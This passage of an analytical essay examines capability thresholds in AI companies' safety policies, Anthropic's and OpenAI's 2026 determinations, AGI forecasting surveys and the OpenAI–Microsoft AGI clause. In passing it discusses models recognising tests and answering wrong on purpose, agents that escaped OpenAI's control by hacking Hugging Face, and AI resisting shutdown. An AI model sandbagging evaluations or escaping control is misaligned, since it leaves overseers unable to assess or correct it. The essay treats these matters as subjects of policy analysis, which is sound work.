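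Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the lower level and kept only the higher one, the doubling of progress. This looks a lot like the moving goalposts that Hendrycks and colleagues complain about in debates over AGI. It also meant that Anthropic no longer had to explain, once a model crossed the lower level, how it had reduced the risk from models that pursue the wrong goals. In practice, less changed than the wording suggests. Anthropic had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the lower level, and the new policy requires a risk report every three to six months.

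The July change dealt with a case that nobody seems to have considered earlier. If a shortage of computing power halved the pace of progress and AI tools doubled it again, AI would be making research twice as productive as it would otherwise be, but the overall pace would not change. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue rather than accelerate. The company added that the threshold, which it intends to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, "has proven difficult to operationalize".

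On 10 November 2026, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the same paragraph in the company's investor filings. On 2 November, Anthropic still expected that it might meet the threshold soon. On 9 November, it wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It based the next day's decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. These statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. But Anthropic didn't name the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expected from them, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website.

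### What Anthropic admitted

When Anthropic published the February rewrite, it said it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Several models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it.

Biology was its main example. Anthropic's models had begun to pass most of the tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high, because a model can know a great deal about viruses without being much use to a beginner in a laboratory. Anthropic therefore supported a long trial with people doing real laboratory work. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

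The company applied its stricter safeguards anyway, as OpenAI later did when it rated Astra High for biology. Doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold matters little when a firm is deciding how to treat its own model, because the firm can assume the worst. But Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and a firm that isn't sure its model has crossed one will persuade very few people.

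The current policy goes further and says that Anthropic can't specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic used to name them in advance but stopped in 2024, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one, and partly because fixed tests could miss new risks. These reasons are sensible, but the change weakens one of the main arguments for replacing the concept of AGI, which is that an operational definition states what observation would settle the matter. Anthropic's thresholds now state what would be dangerous, and the company works out afterwards what counts as evidence of it.

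### The incentive not to declare

Version 3.0 also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the AI policy research organization GovAI examine the changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The earlier policy implied that Anthropic would pause development if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The new one drops that commitment and moves the most demanding security measures into recommendations for the whole industry.

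Anthropic's main reason was competition, since a company that paused alone might fall behind less careful ones. Its other reason, as Williams and Freund report it, was that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, because doing so would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause. Rewording the threshold would not remove this incentive, because the company that bears the duties attached to the threshold also assesses whether a model has crossed it.

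Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive. They point out that an escape clause had always allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones, and they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave promises in place that nobody will follow. They still think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and some may treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

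If a company attaches heavy duties to a threshold, it has a reason to find that its models fall just short. Lighter duties make it easier to admit that a model has crossed, but the admission then requires less of the company. The November determination fits this pattern, since under the current policy crossing the research threshold brings logging, security projects and reports, but no automatic pause. It is only one case, though, and Anthropic disclosed it in a document for investors, whose ability to sue over misleading statements may have encouraged candour more than the lighter duties did.

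On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with the pace of development, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This was the strongest measure the company took that month, and it wasn't on the threshold's list. The policy requires a delay only in certain situations that depend on what competitors are doing, but it lets the company pause whenever it thinks best.

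In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a way round it. If a model is obviously risky but technically falls short, he expects the company to act as though it had crossed. On that view, a threshold mostly reflects a judgement the company has made on other grounds. Mowshowitz would like companies to honour thresholds even when they think a crossing "should not count", since a commitment that holds only when the company agrees with it does little to constrain the company.

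### Vague words

Anthropic's threshold for existing biological and chemical weapons applies to models that can "significantly help" people with basic training. Suppose two in a hundred such people could make a weapon without AI and four could with it. The model would double the number who succeed, but 96 would still fail. Whether that is significant depends on how many people would try and how many each weapon would kill, but the threshold mentions only the potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's phrase "meaningful help" has the same problem.

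Anthropic has removed some of this vagueness. In February 2026, its threshold for *new* weapons also used "significantly help" and covered only weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In May, the company rewrote the threshold so that a model crosses it if it can stand in for one of the few specialists who could design a weapon capable of damage comparable to that of COVID-19. The rewrite made the required ability more exact and extended the threshold to less extreme weapons. A critic can compare the two texts and object to either change separately.

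Defining "dramatic acceleration" as a doubling replaced a phrase with a number, but moved much of the difficulty into measurement. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and it described a higher true figure as plausible. METR, which read the private version, used one of its indicators to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

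These estimates are so uncertain that 1.97 and 2.03 amount to the same evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it. The exact line made the public report less informative here, because the company could truthfully say which side its best estimate fell on and leave out how close it was.

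Still, this disagreement is much smaller than the ones about AGI. Everyone was estimating the same quantity, and their estimates differed by a few hundredths. But Agüera y Arcas and Bach mean different things by AGI, so no measurement could settle their disagreement.

### Tests that stop working

A test is useful for a threshold only while some models fail it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about that report, the company's best tests of research tasks have saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the results to show which model is better. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence. METR has the same problem, with too few tasks longer than 16 hours.

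Without good tests, Anthropic has asked its staff how much the models help them. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, the way Anthropic had framed the questions, and earlier METR research showing that people answer such questions unreliably.

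Trends across many models are better evidence than a survey, but a new model's scores can show that progress has sped up only after the research that produced the model is over. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred, so the current threshold counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one that it observes. This means outsiders have to trust the company's forecasts, which in this case Anthropic kept METR from publishing.

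Models can also recognize that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes. Assessors can easily handle refusals by counting each one as a correct answer, as OpenAI did with Astra, but deliberate wrong answers are much harder to handle because they look exactly like a lack of ability. The policy also warns that once AI has automated research, AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind the risk assessment, so assessors would have to treat some of their own evidence as suspect.

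None of this is a reason to prefer AGI to thresholds. ARC-AGI-2 is also close to saturation, and a model that can recognize a biology test can presumably recognize an intelligence test.

### Dangers missing from the list

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

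This differs from the hacking that led OpenAI to rate Astra Critical. A flaw in a browser affects one program, and its maker can fix it with an update, but a weakness in an encryption algorithm affects every program that relies on it, and replacing the algorithm everywhere can take years.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cryptography. Two of its four thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, one concerns AI systems that might carry out sabotage, and one automated research. The last could extend to cryptography, but Anthropic doesn't mention that field among its examples and for now assesses only AI research. The policy's scope doesn't explain the omission, because Anthropic counts the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as a catastrophic risk, and a practical way to break widely used encryption could plausibly cause that.

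In 2025, Anthropic's policy said that "cyber operations", including the discovery of unknown software flaws, needed serious investigation, but it set no threshold for them. Version 3.0 removed the references to cyber operations and to radiological and nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund found no explanation, and suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these abilities were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Within ten months, OpenAI had restricted a model because of its hacking, and both companies had found the weaknesses in cryptography.

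OpenAI's framework covers more of the danger. A model that used such a weakness to break into many well-protected systems without human help would meet its Critical level for cybersecurity. But that level requires working attacks, and a mathematical discovery can be alarming well before anyone turns it into an attack. Google DeepMind's level for hacking also concerns what a model could do to computers, so it fits an attack better than the discovery behind it.

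Both companies acted despite the gap in Anthropic's list. They told the US government before the public, withheld their methods, and brought forward their own move to the newer standards. They could respond to a danger they had noticed without a threshold, just as they could without deciding whether the models were AGI. But nobody had agreed beforehand on a test, a level and a response, and a less scrupulous company in the same position could have kept quiet without breaking any rule in Anthropic's policy.

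### Abilities that add up

Thresholds can also miss combinations of abilities, like those needed for the bank robbery. Suppose a harmful plan has four steps, and a group without AI has a 20% chance of completing each one. A company tests the steps separately and sets a threshold at 80% for each. A new model raises the group's chance to 70% on every step, so it crosses nothing. But the chance of completing the whole plan has changed a great deal:

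- Without the model: 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or about one in 600
- With the model: 0.7⁴ = 0.24, or about one in four

The danger is 150 times greater, and every test result is below the line. (This assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the others, which is rarely quite true.)

Testing the whole plan would avoid this, and Anthropic's thresholds for new weapons and for sabotage already describe whole plans. Plans that span categories are harder to cover. If the biology team tests biology and the security team tests hacking, a plan that needs a moderate amount of each may be assigned to neither team.

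AI research shows how partial abilities can add up to a large effect. The lower of the 2025 thresholds required a model to do *all* the work of a junior researcher. A model that did nine-tenths of the work of every researcher in the company would not have qualified, though it would speed up the company's progress far more than one artificial junior researcher. Anthropic's engineers are still employed, but *When AI builds itself* reports that they now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. METR also argued, in its criticism of the February risk report, that research could accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it.

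The threshold in force handles this much better. Anthropic doesn't think Mythos 5.2 is close to replacing its research staff, so the first route would not have triggered the threshold in November. The second route measures the combined effect on the pace of progress, whatever mix of abilities produces it, and Anthropic decided it had crossed the threshold by this route.

### How far revision helps

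People who favour thresholds can accept most of these faults and argue that they are easier to tolerate than the faults of the concept of AGI. If one threshold is vague, that doesn't cast doubt on the others. Critics can find the vague wording because it is written down where they can read it, and the company can correct it, after which anyone can compare the new version with the last.

The record supports well the claim that doubt about one threshold need not affect the others. OpenAI could rate Astra Critical for hacking while it remained unsure how much the model would help a novice in a laboratory. A doubtful score in one domain affects a verdict about AGI far more. Under the ten-domain definition, Astra's status as AGI could depend entirely on whether its notes count as long-term memory.

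It also supports the claim about correction fairly well. Anthropic fixed the ambiguity in its February 2026 wording within 37 days, whereas OpenAI has published two definitions of AGI that set different tests, and nobody has reconciled them in years. Anthropic's policy also has a changelog, and Anthropic publishes a copy of most of the recent versions with every change marked.

It published no such copy for version 3.0, by far the largest change. The changelog describes that version as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a separate explanation, which discusses the collective problem at length but not the removal of cyber operations. Readers can still find the change by comparing the two documents, as Williams and Freund did. The corrections also tend to come when models are already close to a threshold, which is when a company has most to gain from moving it. That doesn't prove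 bad faith, because people usually discover what is wrong with a definition by trying to apply it, and some changes, like the one for new weapons, made a threshold easier to cross.

The claim about visibility is the weakest, because the wording of the thresholds is public but much of the evidence isn't. Even publishing the evidence might not settle the matter. METR says much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained significantly uncertain.

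Some thresholds are also much firmer than others, and the difference seems to depend on whether assessors can safely test the harmful act itself. OpenAI's experts could ask Astra to break into a real browser and watch it succeed. But nobody can responsibly ask a novice to make a real pathogen, so assessors have to infer biological risk from written questions and harmless laboratory work. As a result, Anthropic has remained in its zone of ambiguity.

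The research threshold is the least firm of the three and the most like AGI. AI crosses it by the first route if it can do everything that a large group of people does, which is OpenAI's definition of AGI narrowed to one profession. The second route requires a measure of AI's overall capabilities. According to Cotra, the measurement that METR published was an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale based on the common factor in models' scores. An assessor who replaces AGI with this threshold therefore still has to decide which abilities to count and how to combine them. But the decision now has a definite purpose, detecting acceleration, so people can criticize a choice of tests for failing to detect it.

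## What a change of concept would lose

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met its threshold for automated research. Someone who worries that AGI will escape human control might ask whether an escape is now more likely, and the threshold alone isn't enough to answer that. The philosopher P. F. Strawson described this kind of problem in a 1963 reply to Carnap. He argued that replacing a concept with a more exact one changes the subject and leaves the questions people asked with the old concept unanswered.

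### Strawson's objection and two replies

Strawson compared Carnap's method to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, argues that the objection goes beyond this joke. Strawson thought that scientific concepts serve a few narrow purposes, while everyday ones also help us judge people's characters, argue in court and describe how things feel. Philosophical puzzles come from these everyday uses. If the same bath feels warm to one person and cool to another, we may wonder whether the water is really either. Measuring the water at 33 degrees gives us its temperature but doesn't solve the puzzle. Strawson thought that a philosopher can solve it only by finding the faulty step in our reasoning and explaining why it looked right.

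Worries about AGI often rest on the argument that the more intelligent side usually wins a conflict, and that AGI will lead to machines more intelligent than people, so people will lose any conflict with them. Replacing the concept of AGI with capability thresholds doesn't show whether any of these steps is mistaken, or which one. Chalmers's treatment of the argument for an intelligence explosion is better because he replaced "intelligence" but kept the steps, so readers can still see where the argument might fail.

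People who keep the term AGI but redefine it face the same objection, since Belleri (2021) directs it at any inquiry that changes what a word means. Someone who wonders whether a machine is as intelligent as a person could complain that a score across ten domains answers a different question.

Cappelen would abandon the word "democracy", but he thinks a topic can survive a change in a word's meaning, because topics are broader than exact meanings. For example, same-sex marriage was legal throughout Mexico by 2022, so "married" covered couples that some states had previously excluded. People who argue about marriage there today are still discussing the same topic their parents discussed. But if a legislature decided that any two people who share a lease are married, it would have changed the topic. Cappelen's reply therefore shows only that thresholds could be about the same topic as AGI.

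The philosopher Sally Haslanger looks at what people want a concept for. Her best-known proposal defines women partly by their subordinate position in society, because the definition is meant to expose injustice, and matching ordinary usage matters less. On this approach, if people used "AGI" to notice in time that machines might overpower them, thresholds that do this better would continue the same inquiry. But people use the concept of AGI for several purposes, and a replacement that gives timely warning may not help them think about dangers nobody has listed.

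*The Old Problem Problem* finds that Strawson's objection still has no fully satisfactory answer after more than sixty years. But the article is about conceptual engineering in general, and AI safety can get by without a fully general answer. We can translate a particular question into the new terms and see what is missing.

### Translating a question about control

"Will AGI escape human control?" is probably the question that most people who fear AGI care about. Using thresholds and measures that companies and METR already have, we might replace it with four others:

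- Can a model find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help?
- Can AI replace all of a company's research staff, or has it doubled the pace of AI progress?
- Could AI systems that people rely on heavily, with wide access to sensitive assets, plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely?
- Can a model complete tasks that take a person a month?

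OpenAI has in effect answered yes to the first question by rating Astra Critical, and Anthropic has answered yes to the second because of the pace of progress. But the translation has clearly lost something. Even if the other two answers are also yes by next summer, nobody could conclude that AI had escaped human control or was going to, and four noes wouldn't rule out that it ever will.

The new questions replace "will" with "can" or "could", but a model might be able to do everything on the list and still obey its developer for as long as it runs. The questions also leave out how long a loss of control would last. OpenAI's agents escaped its control when they hacked Hugging Face, but people who ask about AGI usually have in mind a loss that nobody can reverse.

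Dropping the concept of AGI would not cause either of these losses. The question "Will AI escape human control?" still covers both the behavior and its permanence. It is arguably a better question, because the Hugging Face agents acted as they did without anyone having called them AGI.

"AGI" adds Gubrud's idea of a machine that can take over nearly every role people have. None of the four questions covers the risks this creates. If such machines ran the power stations, the hospitals and the army, people could still switch them off in principle, but doing so might kill so many people that no government would try. This could happen without the machines hacking anything or deceiving anyone. A ruler who no longer needed soldiers or workers would also have less reason to care whether they obeyed.

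Two more questions would restore much of what was lost:

- If a developer tries to shut down a leading AI system, will it still be running a week later?
- Could a country switch off its most capable AI systems for a month and still feed people and keep its hospitals open?

The first question is about what a system does and the second is about how a society has arranged its work, rather than about a capability threshold. Researchers could investigate both without using the word "AGI", so Strawson's objection doesn't show that we need the word to state the danger. But the question about hospitals comes from the idea of a machine that can replace people everywhere, and that idea may lead to other questions that nobody has thought of yet.

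Pinder distinguishes full from partial explication. A physicist who fully explicates "warmer" uses only temperature when doing physics, but may still say at dinner that the potatoes are warmer than the carrots. A physicist who partially explicates it uses both concepts in physics. Pinder thinks that eliminating the old concept requires a specific reason, such as a discovery that it is unfit for its purpose. There is a good reason to eliminate AGI from triggers, because people can't tell when it has been reached. The reason to eliminate it when working out what could go wrong is much weaker, and keeping the old question beside the new ones does little harm.

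### A difference of 69 years

We can measure how much a small change in a question affects forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023 who had published at leading AI venues in the previous year. 15% of those invited took part. Some forecast when machines would be able to do every task, and others when they would be able to do every job.

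| What respondents had to forecast | Respondents | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
| "all occupations are fully automatable" | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

The survey used the same standard for occupations as for tasks. Machines had to do the whole job without help, better and at lower cost than people. For both questions, respondents were to "think feasibility, not adoption" and ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, as it is for a juror.

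Each person gave three combinations of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averages reach 50% in 2047 and 2116. People often call these years the researchers' median dates, but neither is the middle respondent's answer.

The two dates are hard to reconcile. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do the job too. The date for jobs should be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't an accident of one sample.

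Grace and colleagues don't know why the questions about tasks and jobs got different answers, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have thought of jobs, but not tasks, as including physical work, or may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines despite being told not to. The question about jobs also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to go. That request seems especially likely to matter, because someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably forecast the date for that job, while the phrase "every task" doesn't prompt anyone to look for a hard case.

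The raw answers also differ greatly. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports that when researchers were asked for the chance of success within 20 years, the median was 30% for all tasks and 2% for all jobs. He treats the questions as two ways of asking the same thing and combines the answers, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. But few readers will have seen both the date for tasks and the date for jobs. Of 20 papers Adamczewski checked that cited the survey, seven gave at least one of these dates, and six of those gave only the date for tasks.

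Neither question used the word "AGI", and both had definitions that most people would call clear, yet their dates were 69 years apart. So replacing AGI with a plainer description would not be enough to make forecasts agree. It could also make new forecasts hard to compare with past ones. Grace and colleagues kept the same wording in their 2022 and 2023 surveys, which let them report that the date for tasks had moved from 2060 to 2047. If the wording had changed, nobody could have told how much of that shift came from researchers changing their views and how much from the new question.

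Statisticians have the same problem when they change how they measure inflation, and they can calculate both the old and new figures for a while. Survey designers could give half their respondents the old question and half the new one.

### What has happened to those dates

The dates forecast in 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that within 27 years AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. An OpenAI model solved one of them, Navier–Stokes, in less than three years. That is a good reason not to plan around 2047, the date they gave for all tasks, although that date may be less wrong if mathematics turned out to be unusually easy for AI.

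The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer survey that asked about AGI by name, with forecasts made in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date for it is 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, is 2047.

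These dates are close to the 2023 date for all tasks, but they concern a different event. They exclude physical work, are conditional on the event happening this century, and depend on what the panel will agree about. A footnote in the report also defines AGI as outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating nine-tenths of accountants is much easier than beating the best one, so even here readers can't be sure which event the experts had in mind.

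Experts in the same survey also forecast how long a software task the best model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, which METR could check. Their median was 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR measured a model at 3.1 hours. People could see almost immediately that the experts' forecast was probably too low, whereas an error in the date for AGI might stay hidden for decades.

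Forecasters sometimes do well with fixed measures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for five benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. But those forecasts covered only about a year, which may explain some of their success.

### Meeting the letter of a question

Prediction platforms try to settle in advance what will count as AGI. Metaculus, a website where people publish and score forecasts, has hosted Anthony's question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) since January 2020. A single system has to pass four tests: persuade judges in conversation that it is human, work out what pronouns refer to in tricky sentences, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. A harder question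 about "general" AI includes a complex manual task. In late October 2025, the Metaculus community estimated that the weak version would arrive in October 2027 and the harder one in June 2033.

The conversation test descends from Turing's imitation game, which replaced one question with another much as Carnap did. Aguilera Briones notes that the game took the place of the question of whether machines can think. Machines have now passed a version of it. In the study behind UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges chatted with a person and a machine at the same time and then said which was human. They chose GPT-4.5 over the person 73% of the time when the researchers had told it what sort of character to play, and 36% of the time without those instructions.

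This result is useful to anyone worried about fraud, because it suggests that people can't reliably recognize a machine in a short chat. But it hardly settled whether machines can think, and Strawson could fairly have said that it answered only the question Turing had put in its place. One of the researchers doubted that the judges had been convinced by the kind of intelligence Turing had in mind.

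It wasn't even clear that the result would count on Metaculus. The question's standard for the conversation test was the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* considers this the hardest of the four tests because it is the only one in which people actively try to make the machine fail. But the contest no longer exists. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous".

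The other criteria also caused problems. The exam test requires that a system have seen fewer than ten of the exams in training, which is hard to check because companies rarely disclose what they train on. According to Blockchain News (2026), Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School counted three of the four tests as passed in February 2026, with only the Atari game left. The question could therefore stay open even if a model could do a lawyer's work, because no one had trained it to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. A model could also pass all four tests and be unable to finish a week's project, since the tests are all short.

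Without the criteria, forecasters would have had even less idea what they were predicting, and critics couldn't have complained about the Atari game. But people who read "AGI by 2027" in a headline probably didn't know that the date depended on a computer game from the 1980s. A platform could avoid much of this confusion by naming the tests, instead of AGI, in the question's title.

### What the public hears

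Changing the term also makes it harder for readers who don't follow AI closely to connect new warnings with old ones. Someone who read warnings about AGI in 2023 may not realize that a 2026 notice about "critical cyber capabilities" relates to the same worry. Cappelen points out that a topic can survive a change of words, but this helps readers little unless someone tells them the topic is the same.

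We would need experiments to find out whether a different term would inform people better, because small changes in wording can have surprising effects even on experts. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely it was that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. They asked others how likely this was to happen through human inability to control advanced AI. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the median estimate for it was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question, and the 2022 survey had found the same. The averages were closer, at 19% and 16%. Naming a cause seems to have raised the estimates by making the harm easier to imagine.

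People without this expertise may be even easier to sway. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. So if a poll finds more fear of "superintelligence" than of "AGI", the difference could come as much from how the pollster asked for the answer as from the words themselves.

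A good test would give everyone the same short news story, with one of five phrases assigned to each person at random: "AGI", "AGI" with a one-sentence definition, "superintelligence", "machines that can do nearly all the work people do", or "AI that can break into well-protected computers without human help". If about half of people give a particular answer, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people per phrase, or 8,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two phrases.

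Researchers should measure more than alarm, since the most frightening phrase could also be the most misleading. They could ask people whether the machine in the story is conscious, whether it already exists, and what it can do. They could then describe two systems, one more dangerous than the other, and see which phrase best helps people tell them apart. Comparing the two AGI groups would also test Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' claim that the word's cultural significance doesn't depend on how well anyone defines it. If one added sentence removed most of the misunderstandings, the case for giving up the word in public would be much weaker.

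## Who is entitled to change the concept

Experiments could show which phrase informs people best, but not who should choose it. Most words change their meaning without anyone's permission. AGI is unusual because a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined the term and set out who could announce AGI's arrival and who would lose money as a result. The companies revised those terms repeatedly over seven years, and the revisions show how people use the power to define a concept.

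### The AGI clause

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and received rights to what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". The contract used the definition in OpenAI's charter almost word for word, so AGI meant outperforming people at most economically valuable work. The public could read the 36-page contract only after it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's case against Altman, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

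Only OpenAI could apply the definition. Fortune (2024) quoted OpenAI's description of its structure, under which "the board determines when we've attained AGI" and Microsoft's licences exclude any such system. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, and the exclusion could keep an investor from controlling a technology that was supposed to benefit everyone. But a vague definition favours whoever applies it, and Microsoft would have struggled to prove the board wrong.

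A later agreement, signed in 2023, gave investors more protection. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site. According to documents the site had seen, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder says this condition was added to the older test of paid work, and notes that OpenAI didn't expect to make an annual profit until 2029. OpenAI could therefore no longer free itself from Microsoft until it had systems that could earn enough to pay those investors in full.

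The definition changed with the companies' bargaining positions between the two agreements, though nobody had learned anything new about intelligence. The profit test is also useless for judging danger, because a system might be able to design a pandemic virus without ever earning $100 billion, or might earn that much just by being excellent at selling advertisements.

In October 2025 OpenAI lost the power to declare on its own that it had reached AGI. OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent expert panel would have to verify any such declaration. Microsoft would keep its share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, and its rights to confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. The companies also made the panel's verdict matter less, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would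 last through 2032 even if some of those models were AGI.

The panel could act only after OpenAI had made a declaration, so OpenAI still controlled the timing. The choice of experts also mattered, but the announcement gave neither their names nor the criteria they would use. Panelists who think like Agüera y Arcas would have recognized AGI in the first language models, while panelists who think like Bach would have rejected every system so far. Both panels could have been honest and independent of the two companies.

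A lot of money depended on the answer. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at about 20% and predicted a dispute. It compared the clause with catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass on the risk of disasters. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years disputing what their agreement covered. Catastrophe bonds have since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place.

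OpenAI and Microsoft avoided that fight by removing most of what they would have fought over. In February 2026 they still said that the definition and the process had not changed. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that the payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Quartz (2026) took this to mean that Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has reached AGI, and Willison concluded that the clause was dead. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, because the public documents don't give the companies' reasons or make clear whether the panel still has any role.

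Four months later Brockman told reporters "I think we're there". He could say so freely because, under the April terms, the payments no longer depended on a declaration. If the October terms had still applied, Microsoft's lawyers would have had to ask at once whether his remark was one.

Other contracts may still refer to AGI. In February 2026 Amazon promised OpenAI a further $35 billion, and one event would oblige it to pay within five business days. GeekWire found that the event is redacted in the public filing. Some journalists guessed that it was AGI, and Altman replied that OpenAI was not doing new deals that "stop when AGI gets reached". That doesn't quite answer the question, since the event would start Amazon's payment.

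### Can anyone control what a word means?

The contract gave the two companies power over "AGI" only in their dealings with each other. Newspapers, voters and rival laboratories went on using the word as they liked. Herman Cappelen, who would give up the word "democracy", argued in his 2018 book *Fixing Language* that a word's meaning depends on how a great many people have used it and on facts about the world around them. He argued that nobody controls these factors and that we hardly understand how they combine. On this view, someone who publishes a better definition of AGI has little reason to expect the public to adopt it.

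The record so far supports Cappelen. Morris and colleagues published their levels in 2023, yet Forrester later used "competent AGI" to mean something quite different. But people can control a word's meaning in a small enough setting. *The distinction between generic and specific concepts and why it matters* (van de Poel, 2025) mentions two replies to Cappelen: speakers can change what they themselves mean by a word, and engineers can build a new concept into a particular design. OpenAI, for example, can decide what "critical" means in its own framework, even though it can't decide what the public means by it.

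People argue hard about what words mean, even if nobody controls meanings. The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell explain many of these arguments as negotiations over how to use a word. In a well-known example, two people can agree about how fast the racehorse Secretariat ran and still argue over whether he was an athlete. Neither has to be confused about the horse or about English. Being called an athlete brings a certain kind of admiration, and they disagree about whether a horse should get it.

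Some arguments about Astra look similar. Brockman and Marcus could accept every published test score and still disagree about whether to call the model AGI. Chalmers's method of forbidding the word would show that they agree about the scores, but it could hide the disagreement they care about, over whether OpenAI deserves the credit and attention that the word brings. OpenAI and Microsoft had lawyers negotiate over the word between 2019 and 2026.

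A negotiation is fair only if the people it affects can take part. Matthew Shields calls it "conceptual domination" when some people impose their use of a concept on others without giving them a real chance to challenge it. The AGI clause was probably not a case of this, because Microsoft agreed to it and was strong enough to get it changed. Brockman's announcement wasn't either, since reporters were free to disagree and many experts did. The risk is much greater when a powerful company's definition becomes part of a law or a government contract, because people must then obey it whether or not they had any say.

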